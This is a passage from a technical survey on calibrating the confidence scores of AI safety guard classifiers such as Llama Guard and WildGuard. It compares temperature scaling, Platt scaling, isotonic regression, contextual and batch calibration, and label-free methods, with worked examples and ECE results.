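2. Run the guard on them with its weights fixed, and record the logits of the two label words.
3. Find the number T that gives the lowest average negative log-likelihood on these texts when both logits are divided by it.
4. Divide the logits of every new text by the same T before turning them into probabilities.

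With two labels, confidence depends only on the gap d between the logits:

$$\text{confidence} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-d/T}}$$

Suppose a guard has a gap of 4 on each of 100 calibration texts and labels 88 of them correctly.

| Temperature T | Scaled gap | Confidence | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (uncorrected) | 4 | 0.98 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.88 | 0.37 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.73 | 0.43 |

A temperature above 1 lowers confidence, and one below 1 raises it. The loss is lowest very close to T = 2, where confidence matches the accuracy of 88%. Real guards have a different gap for each text, so the best T is a compromise across texts.

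T is easy to find because the loss has a single minimum as long as the classifier gets at least one calibration example wrong, as Mattei and Loureiro (2026) show in *The Well-Tempered Classifier*. At that minimum, the average loss equals the loss expected if the scaled probabilities were correct. They trace the idea to the statistician David Cox, who used the same parameter in 1958 to test whether yes-or-no forecasts were calibrated.

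In the original experiments, temperature scaling reduced the ECE of a 110-layer image classifier from 16.5% to 1.3%. On film reviews, the only task with two labels, ECE fell from 6.6% to 1.8%. Pinneri and Louizos found that temperature scaling also lowered the ECE of Llama Guard and ShieldGemma.

### Errors that one temperature cannot correct

Temperature scaling divides the difference between the two labels' logits by a positive number T. This never changes the sign of the difference, so every score stays on its side of 0.5. Temperature scaling therefore can't fully correct a guard's confidence on texts it gets wrong more often than right. If a guard labels only 40% of some group of texts correctly, with 98% confidence, the gap between confidence and accuracy is 58 points. Raising T can't bring confidence below 50%, so a gap of at least 10 points remains. It also lowers confidence on every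 other text, including those where high confidence was justified.

A very high temperature can also give an inaccurate guard a low ECE. In tests by Pinneri and Louizos, ShieldGemma's accuracy and ECE on BeaverTails were both about 48%. A temperature high enough to push every confidence to about 50% would cut that ECE to about 2%, but the guard would still misclassify about half of the examples.

A single temperature also cannot correct a bias towards one label. On the WildGuardMix prompts, about 22% of Llama Guard 3's "safe" verdicts are wrong, against 8% of its "unsafe" verdicts. If all its verdicts had the same logit gap, the best temperature would give each a confidence of about 82%, the overall accuracy. The "safe" verdicts would then be overconfident by 4 points and the "unsafe" ones underconfident by 10. ECE would be zero, because all the verdicts would fall into one bin and the two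 errors would cancel.

### Platt scaling and isotonic regression

Platt scaling, an older method, adds an offset. It starts from z, the logit of "unsafe" minus the logit of "safe", and fits two numbers, a and b:

$$p(\text{unsafe}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(az + b)}}$$

Temperature scaling is the special case of Platt scaling with a = 1/T and b = 0. Developers fit both by minimising the negative log-likelihood on a calibration set.

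If a guard is biased towards "safe" so that z is 2 too low for every text, adding 2 to z corrects every score. Dividing z by a temperature of 2 only moves the scores towards one half.

| z | Uncorrected p(unsafe) | Temperature scaling, T = 2 | Platt scaling, a = 1, b = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | 0.7% | 7.6% | 4.7% |
| −1 | 26.9% | 37.8% | 73.1% |
| 3 | 95.3% | 81.8% | 99.3% |

The second text changes from "safe" to "unsafe", which is an improvement only if the offset is right. An offset alone, with a = 1, also corrects exactly for a change in the share of unsafe items. If that share falls from 50% to 5%, b = ln(1/19), or about −2.9.

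Mattei and Loureiro prove that temperature scaling is the only correction linear in the logits that never changes a predicted label. Adding an offset can therefore change some labels, and more flexible methods that preserve every label have to be nonlinear.

Isotonic regression assumes less about the shape of the error than the other two methods. It fits a step function from raw scores to corrected ones, requiring only that the corrected score never fall as the raw score rises. Suppose five calibration texts have scores of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.9, and are safe, unsafe, safe, unsafe and unsafe. The texts at 0.4 and 0.6 are in the wrong order, so the method averages their labels, counting safe as 0 and unsafe as 1. The corrected scores are 0, 0.5, 0.5, 1 and 1. Isotonic regression can fit curved patterns of error that the other two methods can't, but in this example it gives three texts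 scores of 0 or 1, which imply complete certainty, after fitting to only five texts.

The extra flexibility did not help much in the original comparison. On the film reviews, Guo and colleagues measured an ECE of 1.84% after temperature scaling, the same after a version with an offset, and 1.65% after isotonic regression. On photographs of 200 bird species, the ECE was 5.2% after isotonic regression and 1.9% after temperature scaling. The calibration and test examples came from the same dataset, so a simple change in confidence was often enough. A guard used on a new kind of text may also need an offset.

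### Temperatures fitted on XSTest

Liu and colleagues fitted temperatures on the 450 prompts of XSTest and say that these temperatures are also effective on their other datasets. However, their averages for prompts include XSTest itself. The table shows XSTest separately from the six other prompt sets.

| Guard model | XSTest, before (%) | XSTest, after (%) | Six other sets, before (%) | Six other sets, after (%) |
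|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 20.5 | 9.4 | 29.8 | 29.1 |
| Llama Guard 2 | 12.2 | 11.1 | 24.7 | 24.0 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 13.9 | 11.5 | 16.5 | 16.9 |
| Aegis-Guard Defensive | 23.5 | 18.7 | 22.6 | 23.5 |
| Aegis-Guard Permissive | 18.6 | 11.4 | 22.5 | 23.5 |
| WildGuard | 5.0 | 4.2 | 16.0 | 15.6 |

On XSTest, average ECE fell by 4.6 points, as expected given that the same prompts were used for fitting and testing. On the other six sets, it averaged 22.0% before scaling and 22.1% after. The temperature fitted on XSTest raised ECE in 15 of the 36 combinations of guard and dataset, but it lowered ECE for all six guards on the Aegis prompts, by 1 to 6 points.

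The results for responses are better. Average ECE over the four response datasets fell for eight of the nine guards, by up to 3.3 points. On responses to jailbreak prompts, temperature scaling reduced Llama Guard 3's ECE from 20.8% to 8.8%. This is surprising because the study uses XSTest only as a set of prompts, so the temperatures apparently worked on a different task as well as on other datasets. The most likely reason is that the guards are overconfident on nearly every dataset, so a temperature fitted on almost any of them will move the scores in the right direction.

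The average ECE of the ninth guard, MD-Judge, rose from 11.4% to 14.5%. Its ECE rose on all four datasets, and the largest increase was on the WildGuardMix responses, from 7.7% to 13.0%. MD-Judge initially had the best calibration on responses and was not generally overconfident, so a correction based on unrelated texts could worsen its calibration the most. An operator should therefore check whether a guard needs correcting in its own domain before applying a temperature fitted on other data.

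### One hundred in-domain examples

Liu and colleagues also fitted temperatures for the three generations of Llama Guard on 100 examples set aside from the WildGuardMix training split. On the WildGuardMix test set, they compared these with the temperatures fitted on XSTest. The model weights were the same, so only the calibration set differed. The table gives the ECE in per cent.

| Guard model and task | Uncorrected | T from XSTest | T from WildGuardMix |
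|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard, prompts | 28.6 | 26.0 | 19.9 |
| Llama Guard 2, prompts | 26.8 | 26.0 | 19.9 |
| Llama Guard 3, prompts | 20.5 | 20.4 | 16.4 |
| Llama Guard, responses | 14.2 | 14.0 | 11.6 |
| Llama Guard 2, responses | 12.8 | 13.6 | 9.8 |
| Llama Guard 3, responses | 11.1 | 13.0 | 8.6 |

The in-domain temperature was better in all six cases. On prompts, it lowered ECE by an average of 6.6 points, compared with 1.2 points for the XSTest temperature. On responses, the XSTest temperature left Llama Guard 2 and 3 worse calibrated than no correction, while the in-domain temperature improved both. XSTest had more than four times as many examples as the in-domain data, so a shortage of examples cannot explain its poorer results.

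One likely reason for the difference on prompts is that WildGuardMix is harder than XSTest. Based on the error rates in the same paper, Llama Guard classified about 84% of the XSTest prompts correctly but only 72% of the WildGuardMix prompts. A temperature that suits its accuracy on XSTest will leave it overconfident on WildGuardMix. The share of unsafe prompts doesn't explain the difference, since it is about 44% in both datasets.

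A temperature fitted on one dataset can worsen calibration on another even when the classifier is about equally accurate on both. Llama Guard 2 and 3 were right on about 90% of the XSTest prompts and 91% of the WildGuardMix responses, but the temperature fitted on XSTest raised their calibration error on the WildGuardMix responses. The best temperature also depends on how large the logit gaps are and how many of the large gaps belong to wrong verdicts, and both can differ between datasets with the same accuracy.

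Even the in-domain temperature left ECEs of 16% to 20% on prompts, far above the study's 10% threshold. One probable cause is the guards' tendency to answer "safe", which no single temperature can correct. Llama Guard missed 61% of the unsafe prompts and wrongly flagged only 2% of the safe ones. The search range may also have limited the correction. The team considered only temperatures up to 5, whereas Hu found best values of 5.7 to 8.1 for four general-purpose models used as moderators.

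This is the most direct evidence that in-domain data helps calibration, but it is narrow. It covers one target dataset, one family of guards and apparently a single draw of 100 examples, and another draw could give somewhat different temperatures. It also compares in-domain data with only one alternative, XSTest, which is a small and unusual set of short prompts. A broad mixture of safety data might have worked better.

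In *When Should We Trust Medical Image Models?*, Zhang, Lam and colleagues (2026) report a similar result for chest X-rays. They fitted temperatures on images from one source and applied them to images from another hospital. ECE barely changed, and confidence in wrong predictions rose in all four cases.

### Baszta on unfamiliar prompts

In August 2026, the company Billennium described Baszta, a Polish safety classifier whose scores failed in a new domain. The 124-million-parameter model outputs a separate logit for each of five categories (hate, vulgarity, sexual content, crime and self-harm) instead of a verdict token, so each category can have its own temperature and threshold.

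The new domain was Gadzi Język, a set of 520 Polish prompts. Most are commands, such as "Devise a strategy", while most of the classifier's tuning texts were statements. An early version, Baszta 0.2, averaged an F1 of 0.90 across the five categories on validation data from its own domain. On Gadzi Język, with the usual threshold of 0.5, the average was 0.18.

To find the cause, *Baszta* compares how well the classifier ranked the new prompts, measured by AUC, with the average probability it gave to prompts that belong to a category.

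| Category | AUC, new prompts | Mean probability, new prompts | Mean probability, own domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 0.93 | 0.21 | 0.78 |
| Self-harm | 0.94 | 0.27 | 0.81 |
| Crime | 0.72 | 0.19 | 0.83 |

For sexual content and self-harm, the ranking was still very good, but the probabilities had fallen to about a third of their former level or less, so nearly all of these prompts were classified as safe at a threshold of 0.5. The paper concludes that the problem was calibration rather than discrimination. This is convincing for these two categories but less so for crime, where the AUC of 0.72 shows that the ranking had also weakened. Vulgarity has only four examples, too few to judge.

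The team first tried Platt scaling and isotonic regression, fitted on validation data from the old domain. Each raised average F1 on the new prompts only from 0.18 to 0.22. They then took a later version, Baszta 1.0, and split Gadzi Język into 172 prompts for fitting and 348 for testing. On the test prompts, average F1 was 0.49 without correction, 0.60 with a fitted threshold for each category, and 0.70 with a fitted temperature and threshold for each category.

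The experiment is better evidence for in-domain fitting data than for temperature scaling, although the paper presents it as temperature scaling succeeding where the two other methods failed. Platt scaling and isotonic regression used fitting data from the old domain, while temperature scaling used data from the new one. The model version also differed, and only temperature scaling was paired with fitted thresholds. A fair comparison would have fitted all three methods on the same 172 prompts.

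The last step of the improvement, from 0.60 to 0.70, is also odd because a temperature cannot improve F1 for a developer who can choose any threshold. Dividing a category's logits by a positive number keeps the texts in the same order, so every threshold on the scaled scores corresponds to one on the original scores. The gain probably came from how the team searched for thresholds. All the thresholds in the paper are multiples of 0.025, and very low scores would all lie below the smallest of these. A high temperature raises such scores towards 0.5, where widely spaced thresholds can separate them.

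The temperatures also did not improve average ECE, which rose slightly from 9.2% to 10.7% over all 520 prompts, although the Brier score improved from 0.075 to 0.068. The 520 prompts include those used to fit the temperatures.

When the team added 340 synthetic requests about crime, written as commands, to the tuning data, the mean probability of "crime" on the real crime prompts rose from 0.19 towards 0.55. Temperature scaling could not have had this effect, because it can bring a score of 0.19 closer to 0.5 but never past it.

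Two other changes to training show how misleading in-domain results can be: giving more weight to examples from rare categories, and averaging the classifier's internal vectors for all the tokens instead of using a single summary vector.

| Version | F1, own domain | F1, new prompts | ECE, new prompts (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baszta 1.0 | 0.911 | 0.699 | 9.2 |
| More weight on rare categories | 0.914 | 0.656 | 13.3 |
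| Averaged vectors | 0.914 | 0.606 | 10.9 |

Both changes raised in-domain F1 by about 0.3 points, a gain small enough to be chance, but worsened both F1 and calibration on the new prompts. A developer who chose a version by in-domain F1 alone would have rejected the one that performed best on the new prompts.

### A calibration set with almost no safe text

The 172 prompts used to fit Baszta's temperatures came from Gadzi Język, where 505 of the 520 prompts are about crime and all involve some kind of harm. Flagging everything as crime scores very well on such a set, and the fitting procedure produced a temperature of 4.3 and a threshold of 0.025 for crime, equivalent to a threshold of about one in seven million on the original scale. In a separate test, the classifier then flagged every safe text.

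The team repaired this by fitting the same weights again on half of a validation set of 4,522 texts, of which 1,741 are safe.

| | Fitted on Gadzi Język | Fitted on balanced data |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature for crime | 4.3 | 0.65 |
| Threshold for crime | 0.025 | 0.20 |
| Same threshold on the original scores | 0.00000014 | 0.29 |
| Safe texts flagged | 100% | 5.5% |
| Average F1, balanced data | 0.74 | 0.95 |
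| Average F1, Gadzi Język | 0.70 | 0.50 |

One calibration set lowered the classifier's confidence about crime, and the other raised it. The second version is usable, but it lost most of the improvement on the new prompts. The balanced data came from the old domain, so the team had to choose between a set with the right kind of prompt and one with the right mix of safe and unsafe texts. A proper calibration set for this classifier would include both harmful commands and harmless commands in the same style.

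The mix of safe and unsafe texts also matters for guards with a verdict token. Llama Guard 3 correctly classifies 65% of the unsafe WildGuardMix prompts and 96% of the safe ones. The table shows the overall accuracy that a fitted temperature would have to match for different mixes if these two rates stayed the same.

| Unsafe texts in the calibration set | Accuracy of Llama Guard 3 |
|---|---|
| 100% | 65% |
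| 50% | 80% |
| 5% | 94% |

Fitting a temperature on a collection of attacks will make this guard very underconfident on ordinary traffic. To avoid this, a team can draw its calibration texts at random from the traffic, or draw extra unsafe texts and weight each example so that the mix matches the traffic. Random sampling is simpler, but it finds few unsafe texts when they are rare. If 5% of traffic is unsafe, 200 random texts will contain about 10 unsafe ones.

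### How many labelled examples are enough

Temperature scaling fits a single number, so it needs fewer examples than the alternatives. Khan and Misri (2026), in *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon*, measured this for Laya, a model that chooses between options such as categories of support tickets. They recalibrated Laya separately for each group of questions and counted how many labelled examples per group each method needed to bring the error close to its lowest level.

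| Method | Labelled examples per group |
|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | 10 |
| Platt scaling | 20 |
| Histogram binning | 40 |
| Isotonic regression | 80 |

Histogram binning replaces each score with the share of correct answers among calibration examples with similar scores. With 320 examples per group, Platt scaling had the lowest error, so the best method depends on how many labels are available. Language models produced all the texts and labels in this study, and the task was not content moderation, so the ranking of the methods is more informative than the exact numbers.

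Other studies suggest using larger calibration sets. In tests on an image classifier, *Auditing Routing Entropy as an Uncertainty Signal in Attention-Residual Transformers* (2026) found that average ECE fell from 2.4% with 250 calibration examples to 1.1% with 5,000, but barely changed between 2,500 and 5,000. For an older type of classifier, *Obtaining Calibrated Probabilities from Boosting* (2012) found that Platt scaling beat isotonic regression on calibration sets of fewer than about 2,000 cases, because isotonic regression overfits small sets more easily.

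By a rough calculation, a guard that is right 90% of the time will have a measured accuracy on 100 random texts that is typically off by about 3 percentage points. A temperature that matches confidence to that accuracy will leave the confidence off by a similar amount. The typical error is 1.5 points with 400 texts and 6 points with 25. So 100 texts are enough to correct an ECE of 20%, but not to tell whether an ECE of 3% needs correcting.

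For accurate guards, the number of mistakes the guard makes on the calibration set matters more than the set's size. If it makes none, the loss keeps falling as the temperature approaches zero, so the fitted temperature pushes every confidence towards 100%. A guard that is right 98% of the time has a 13% chance of making no mistakes on 100 random texts, and a 36% chance on 50. Mattei and Loureiro suggest forbidding temperatures below 1 so that the correction can never add confidence.

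The same problem arises when a developer reuses tuning examples for calibration, because the guard may make almost no mistakes on them. A developer with 500 in-domain labels should therefore hold some back, for example by tuning on 400 and fitting the temperature on the other 100.

Separate temperatures for different groups of texts can work better than one, but each group needs its own labels. Laya was overconfident by 22 points on questions with 12 options and underconfident by 5 on those with three to five. A single temperature for all questions raised overall ECE from 7.3% to 17.3%, while separate temperatures reduced the average error across groups from 14.3% to 7.3%. When Khan and Misri fitted the temperatures without one of their seven datasets and tested on that dataset, the average error was 9.9%, so the temperatures kept some of their benefit on new data. Guard models could also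 need opposite corrections for prompts and responses, or for different categories of harm.

Adding more labels cannot fix a calibration set whose labels leave out real disagreement among annotators. *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (2026) points out that the usual fitting procedure treats every label as certain. If six of ten annotators call a text unsafe and the dataset records only the majority view, the procedure favors 99% confidence in "unsafe" over 60%. If the dataset also recorded how the annotators split, a developer could fit the temperature to the 60% instead.

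## Corrections that need no labelled data from the domain

An operator who has just launched a guard model may have plenty of traffic but no labels for it. Contextual calibration can still correct the model's scores using a blank input, and batch calibration can do so using a batch of unlabelled texts. Liu and colleagues tested both on guard models. Newer methods, such as Thermometer, also need no labels from the domain, but some need labelled data from elsewhere.

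### Contextual calibration

In *Calibrate Before Use* (2021), Zhao, Wallace and colleagues developed contextual calibration for GPT-3, an early large language model that could learn a task from a few examples in its prompt. Those examples also biased its answers. After a prompt with one negative and one positive film review, GPT-3 gave the meaningless input "N/A" a 62% probability of being positive. An unbiased model should give 50%, so the team used the difference to correct the scores of real reviews.

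For a guard model, the correction divides the probability of each label by its probability on a blank input, written ∅ here, and rescales the results to sum to one:

$$\hat{p}(\text{unsafe} \mid X) = \frac{p(\text{unsafe} \mid X) \,/\, p(\text{unsafe} \mid \varnothing)}{p(\text{unsafe} \mid X) \,/\, p(\text{unsafe} \mid \varnothing) + p(\text{safe} \mid X) \,/\, p(\text{safe} \mid \varnothing)}$$

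The correction multiplies the odds of "unsafe" by p(safe | ∅) / p(unsafe | ∅), where ∅ is a blank input. If a guard gives "safe" a probability of 0.80 on a blank input, the factor is 0.80/0.20 = 4, and a score of 0.30 rises to 0.63. This is equivalent to Platt scaling with a = 1 and b = ln 4, except that the offset b comes from a blank input instead of labelled texts.

Zhao and colleagues wanted more accurate predicted labels, which they note is a different goal from matching confidence to accuracy. Their version ends with a softmax instead of simple rescaling. This leaves the predicted labels unchanged, but it would turn a score of 90% into 83% even for a model with no bias.

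The choice of blank input also affects accuracy. On film reviews, GPT-3's accuracy was 66.5% without correction, 69.1% when the blank input was "the", and 79.4% when it was "the man". Zhao and colleagues averaged over three blank inputs to reduce this effect, while Liu and colleagues used a single space as the blank input.

### WildGuard and Aegis-Guard Defensive

WildGuard gives a blank prompt a 99.5% probability of being safe, so contextual calibration multiplies its odds of "unsafe" by 99.5/0.5, or about 199. Aegis-Guard Defensive gives a blank prompt only a 29.4% probability of being safe, so calibration lowers its odds of "unsafe", multiplying them by 29.4/70.6, or about 0.42.

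| Original p(unsafe) | Corrected, WildGuard | Corrected, Aegis-Guard Defensive |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 17% | 0.04% |
| 1% | 67% | 0.4% |
| 10% | 96% | 4% |
| 50% | 99.5% | 29% |
| 90% | 99.9% | 79% |

After the correction, WildGuard flags every prompt it originally scored above 0.5%. This is ideal for the HarmBench prompts, which are all harmful, and its ECE there fell from 6.3% to 0.1%. On OpenAI's moderation dataset, where 31% of the texts are unsafe, its ECE rose from 33.8% to 58.7%. That is not far from the 69% ECE of a guard that called every text unsafe with complete certainty.

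Contextual calibration transfers poorly from film reviews to safety. An input with no content, such as "N/A", is neither a positive nor a negative review, but as a prompt it is harmless, so WildGuard is right to call it safe. Contextual calibration wrongly treats that answer as bias and corrects for it.

Aegis-Guard Defensive misclassifies the blank prompt, so in its case the correction fixes a real error. Its ECE fell from 30.2% to 15.6% on OpenAI's dataset and from 20.5% to 9.5% on ToxicChat. On HarmBench it rose from 50.5% to 58.7%, because the corrected guard flags fewer harmful prompts.

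The corrected Defensive version has almost the same ECE as the uncorrected Permissive version, with a difference of at most 2.3 points on each of the 11 datasets. The Permissive version is nearly neutral on a blank prompt, with a 53% probability of "safe". The correction, which uses one number from a blank input, therefore seems to have removed most of the effect of counting "Needs Caution" texts as unsafe, although similar ECEs do not prove that the two versions' scores match.

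### Batch calibration

Zhou, Wan and colleagues (2023) argue in *Batch Calibration* that blank inputs are misleading when a task involves two texts. In one of their tasks, the model decides whether a sentence answers a question. If both are "N/A", they look like a match, so the model favours "yes" for a reason unrelated to its usual bias. Contextual calibration reduced the accuracy of a small version of Google's PaLM 2 on this task from 81% to 57%.

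Batch calibration replaces the blank input with the average score over M unlabelled texts:

$$\bar{p}(y) = \frac{1}{M} \sum_{i=1}^{M} p(y \mid X_i), \qquad \hat{p}(\text{unsafe} \mid X) = \frac{p(\text{unsafe} \mid X) \,/\, \bar{p}(\text{unsafe})}{p(\text{unsafe} \mid X) \,/\, \bar{p}(\text{unsafe}) + p(\text{safe} \mid X) \,/\, \bar{p}(\text{safe})}$$

Zhou and colleagues found that about ten unlabelled texts were enough for good accuracy, and a system can update the average as new texts arrive. Liu and colleagues used each full test set as one batch.

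The second formula is the correction for a changed share of unsafe items, with the old share set to the guard's average score and the new share set to one half. Batch calibration therefore in effect assumes that half the texts in every batch are unsafe.

Suppose a batch contains 100 unsafe prompts, and a guard scores half of them at 0.9 and half at 0.7. The average score is 0.8, so the correction multiplies the odds of "unsafe" by 0.2/0.8 = 0.25.

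| Original score | Corrected score | Corrected label |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.69 | Unsafe |
| 0.7 | 0.37 | Safe |

The guard, which was right about all 100 prompts, is now wrong about half of them, and its ECE rises from 20% to 47%. ECE also rose on SimpleSafetyTests, where every prompt is harmful. Llama Guard's rose from 32.6% to 43.2% and WildGuard's from 4.4% to 25.2%.

Ordinary traffic has the opposite problem, because most of it is harmless. If 5% of texts are unsafe and the guard is perfectly calibrated, its average score is 5%. Batch calibration then multiplies the odds by 19, so a text with a correct score of 20% rises to 83%. In a live system, a burst of harmful prompts would also raise the average and so lower the score of each prompt in the burst.

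The table gives the average ECE of the six guards that classify prompts, calculated from the results of Liu and colleagues.

| Prompt dataset | Unsafe | No correction (%) | Contextual (%) | Batch (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToxicChat | 13% | 15.0 | 18.3 | 22.6 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 31% | 19.4 | 29.1 | 20.5 |
| WildGuardMix | 44% | 19.4 | 15.6 | 16.2 |
| XSTest | 44% | 15.6 | 17.8 | 14.9 |
| Aegis | 65% | 24.8 | 22.9 | 24.6 |
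| SimpleSafetyTests | 100% | 16.2 | 13.1 | 35.1 |
| HarmBench | 100% | 37.2 | 33.6 | 45.9 |

Liu and colleagues suspect that batch calibration did badly because the share of unsafe items varies so much between datasets. The figures support this explanation, since batch calibration lowered the average error on the three datasets closest to half unsafe and raised it on the other four, most of all on SimpleSafetyTests.

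The results for responses follow the same pattern. On the three response datasets that are 45% to 55% unsafe, batch calibration raised ECE in only one of 27 combinations of guard and dataset, by 0.1 points. On the WildGuardMix responses, of which 17% are unsafe, it raised ECE for seven of the nine guards. An operator with a good estimate of the share of unsafe texts could use that estimate in place of one half, which should avoid much of the increase.

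### Contextual calibration on prompts and responses

Liu and colleagues conclude that contextual calibration is effective for prompts, while temperature scaling is better for responses. Averaged over the seven prompt datasets, contextual calibration lowered the ECE of every guard except WildGuard. On responses, it raised the average ECE of seven of the nine guards, and that of MD-Judge, the best calibrated of them, rose from 11.4% to 33.3%. Liu and colleagues attribute this to response classification involving both a prompt and a response, so that blank inputs give a poor estimate of the guard's bias. Zhou and colleagues raised the same objection.

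The two datasets with only harmful prompts account for much of this contrast. Five of the six guards lean towards "safe" on a blank prompt, so the correction pushes them towards "unsafe", which is very unlikely to increase the error when every prompt is harmful. The next table separates out the five datasets that contain both harmful and safe prompts. Each cell gives the average ECE in per cent before and after contextual calibration.

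| Guard model | All seven prompt sets | Five mixed prompt sets | Four response sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 28.5 → 25.8 | 19.7 → 17.8 | 22.7 → 19.1 |
| Llama Guard 2 | 22.9 → 20.0 | 20.7 → 22.0 | 23.2 → 30.2 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 16.1 → 15.4 | 19.2 → 19.9 | 24.0 → 30.6 |
| Aegis-Guard Defensive | 22.7 → 21.7 | 19.7 → 15.2 | 26.1 → 19.0 |
| Aegis-Guard Permissive | 22.0 → 21.8 | 15.5 → 15.7 | 19.4 → 20.0 |
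| WildGuard | 14.4 → 24.1 | 18.1 → 33.7 | 18.8 → 20.8 |

On both the mixed prompt sets and the responses, contextual calibration helped only Llama Guard and Aegis-Guard Defensive. Whether it works therefore seems to depend more on the guard than on the task.

The size of the correction is a partial explanation. Llama Guard gives a blank prompt a 75.5% probability of being safe, so the correction multiplies its odds of "unsafe" by only 3, which is reasonable for a guard that misses nearly half of unsafe texts. The factor is about 90 for Llama Guard 2 and 199 for WildGuard, which is far too large. WildGuard gives a blank response a lower probability of being safe (77.7%), so its factor for responses is only 3.5, and its error rises much less on responses than on prompts.

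The presence of two texts may still matter. Llama Guard 2 lost 7 points on responses but only about 1 on mixed prompts, although its factors for the two tasks are similar.

Liu and colleagues also found that contextual calibration lowered the six guards' average ECE on jailbreak prompts from 50.8% to 43.9%. But those prompts are all harmful too, so this result is no evidence that the correction would help on a mixture of jailbreaks and ordinary requests. Aegis-Guard Defensive is the only guard that the correction pushes towards "safe", and its ECE on the jailbreak prompts rose from 40.4% to 54.5%.

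### Predicting a temperature from unlabelled texts

Shen, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Thermometer*, describe a method that learns from labelled data in other domains how to choose a temperature for a new one. A small neural network, ψ, reads the language model's internal representation of each text, φ(X), and predicts a temperature. For a new task, the method averages the predictions over N unlabelled texts and uses the result for all of them:

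$$\hat{T} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \psi(\phi(X_i))$$

To train the network, the team used labelled datasets from many tasks and the same loss as in ordinary temperature scaling.

The main test used a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model and exam questions in 57 subjects. For each subject, the team trained the network on the other 56.

| Correction | Labels needed from the tested subject | Average ECE (%) |
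|---|---|---|
| None | None | 26.0 |
| One temperature fitted on the other subjects | None | 11.9 |
| Thermometer | None | 7.8 |
| Temperature fitted on the tested subject | All | 6.2 |

Most of the improvement came from using any sensible temperature, since the model was generally overconfident. Thermometer removed most of the remaining gap to a temperature fitted on the subject's own labels. Fitting a temperature on those labels worked better than Thermometer only with about 30 or more labelled questions. With the same model on a more varied collection of 23 tasks, Thermometer did about as well as a single temperature from the other tasks, so it may need training tasks that resemble the new one.

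Thermometer also needs many such tasks. Its error fell sharply as the number of training subjects rose from five to ten, and more slowly from ten to 56. For a guard model, the natural equivalent would be a large collection of safety datasets with different policies and kinds of text. Pham and colleagues trained Thermometer on a narrower set of 1,000 public safety cases, most of them rewritten in several formats, such as conversations and records of AI agents. Even so, their guard's average ECE on three unfamiliar benchmarks was 10% with Thermometer, compared with 15% with contextual calibration.

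Thermometer only predicts a temperature, so it cannot correct a guard's bias towards one label. Contextual and batch calibration can correct this bias, but they cannot correct general overconfidence because they shift every text's log-odds by the same amount. An operator could combine the two kinds of correction, but errors in the estimated bias would carry over into the combined result.

### Base models and paraphrases as substitutes for labels

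Two other methods rely on the observation that language models are often well calibrated after their initial training on text but become overconfident when developers tune them into assistants. *BaseCal* (Tan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) feeds the tuned model's answer into the base model, the version before tuning, and uses the probability that the base model assigns to it as the confidence. Across five datasets and three model families, this reduced ECE by an average of 43% relative to the best competing methods without labels. *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* (2025) also uses the base model as a reference, together with unlabelled texts from the target domain.

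These methods need no safety labels, but they were designed for general-purpose models. The base model may be a poor reference for a guard because it has not been trained on examples of the guard's policy. The base model of the first Llama Guard could not produce a well-formed verdict.

Pinneri and Louizos tuned the guard's weights using paraphrases instead of labels. They had a small language model rewrite texts from ToxiGen, a hate speech dataset, and tuned each guard to give all versions of a text about the same score. The shared target was usually cautious. For example, if a few paraphrases looked much safer than the rest, the target was the 25th percentile of the safety scores. The tuning data came from outside the test domain, yet ECE on the chatbot responses in BeaverTails fell by up to 40%. Combining this tuning with temperature scaling, which needs labels, worked best.

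A guard can become more consistent but less accurate. When Pinneri and Louizos used the plain average of the scores as the target, the guards' classifications changed less often between paraphrases, but accuracy fell because the guards shifted towards classifying everything as safe.

The paraphrases can also be wrong. In one case, "Don't let anyone in" became "Prevent any unauthorized access", and Llama Guard 3's safety score rose from 0.21 to 0.90. The second sentence is arguably more harmless, so a different score was partly justified. The team used a language model to filter out such pairs, but on a standard test only 64% of the pairs it accepted were close paraphrases according to human ratings. Accepting only its most confident judgements raised this to 92% but missed more than nine in ten of the true paraphrases.

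## Training objectives and scoring methods that change calibration

Two guards tuned on the same examples can still assign very different probabilities, because their developers also choose the training objective and how to turn the model's output into a score. Most guards learn only to predict the verdict token. Several designs from 2025 and 2026 depart from this, and a few of the experiments keep the tuning data fixed, which shows how much the objective itself affects the probabilities.

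### UniGuard's calibration loss

Guards tuned on prompts and responses often miss the same harm in an AI agent's records, such as when an agent leaks protected data through a tool call rather than in a reply. Pham and colleagues designed UniGuard to recognise harm in any format. They took 1,000 cases from public safety datasets and had a language model rewrite them as conversations, records of a single agent, and records of several agents working together. With the original prompts and responses, this gave 8,482 examples, about 70% of them agent records. They then replaced the verdict token of the smallest Qwen3Guard with a small layer that returns a probability for each label, and tuned the model on these examples.

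Training minimises the sum of three losses. Cross-entropy rewards correct labels. A contrastive loss makes the model's internal representations of the same case more alike across formats, and those of different cases less alike. The calibration loss compares the model's confidence on one version of a case with its performance on the other versions:

$$\ell_i = 0.2 \, \max(0,\; c_i - r_i - 0.05)^2 + 0.1 \, \max(0,\; r_i - c_i - 0.05)^2$$

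Here $c_i$ is the confidence on version i, and $r_i$ is the average probability that the model gives to the correct label on other versions with the same label. There is no penalty for gaps of up to 0.05 between the two. Beyond that, the penalty for overconfidence is twice the penalty for underconfidence, because a confident mistake on an unfamiliar format does more harm than an unnecessary referral to a human.

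Suppose the model correctly labels a prompt unsafe with 97% confidence but assigns "unsafe" a probability of only 60% on the agent record of the same case. The penalty is 0.2 × 0.32², or about 0.020, for the prompt and 0.1 × 0.32², or about 0.010, for the record. The loss therefore lowers confidence on the prompt and, less strongly, raises it on the record.

This method uses $r_i$ as a substitute for accuracy on new texts, but $r_i$ may overestimate that accuracy because it is calculated from tuning examples. If a model has memorised every version of a case, its $r_i$ will be near 1 and the method will not penalise near-total confidence. Each training batch also held only two versions of a case, so each estimate of $r_i$ depended on a single other version.

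### The loss compared with the data

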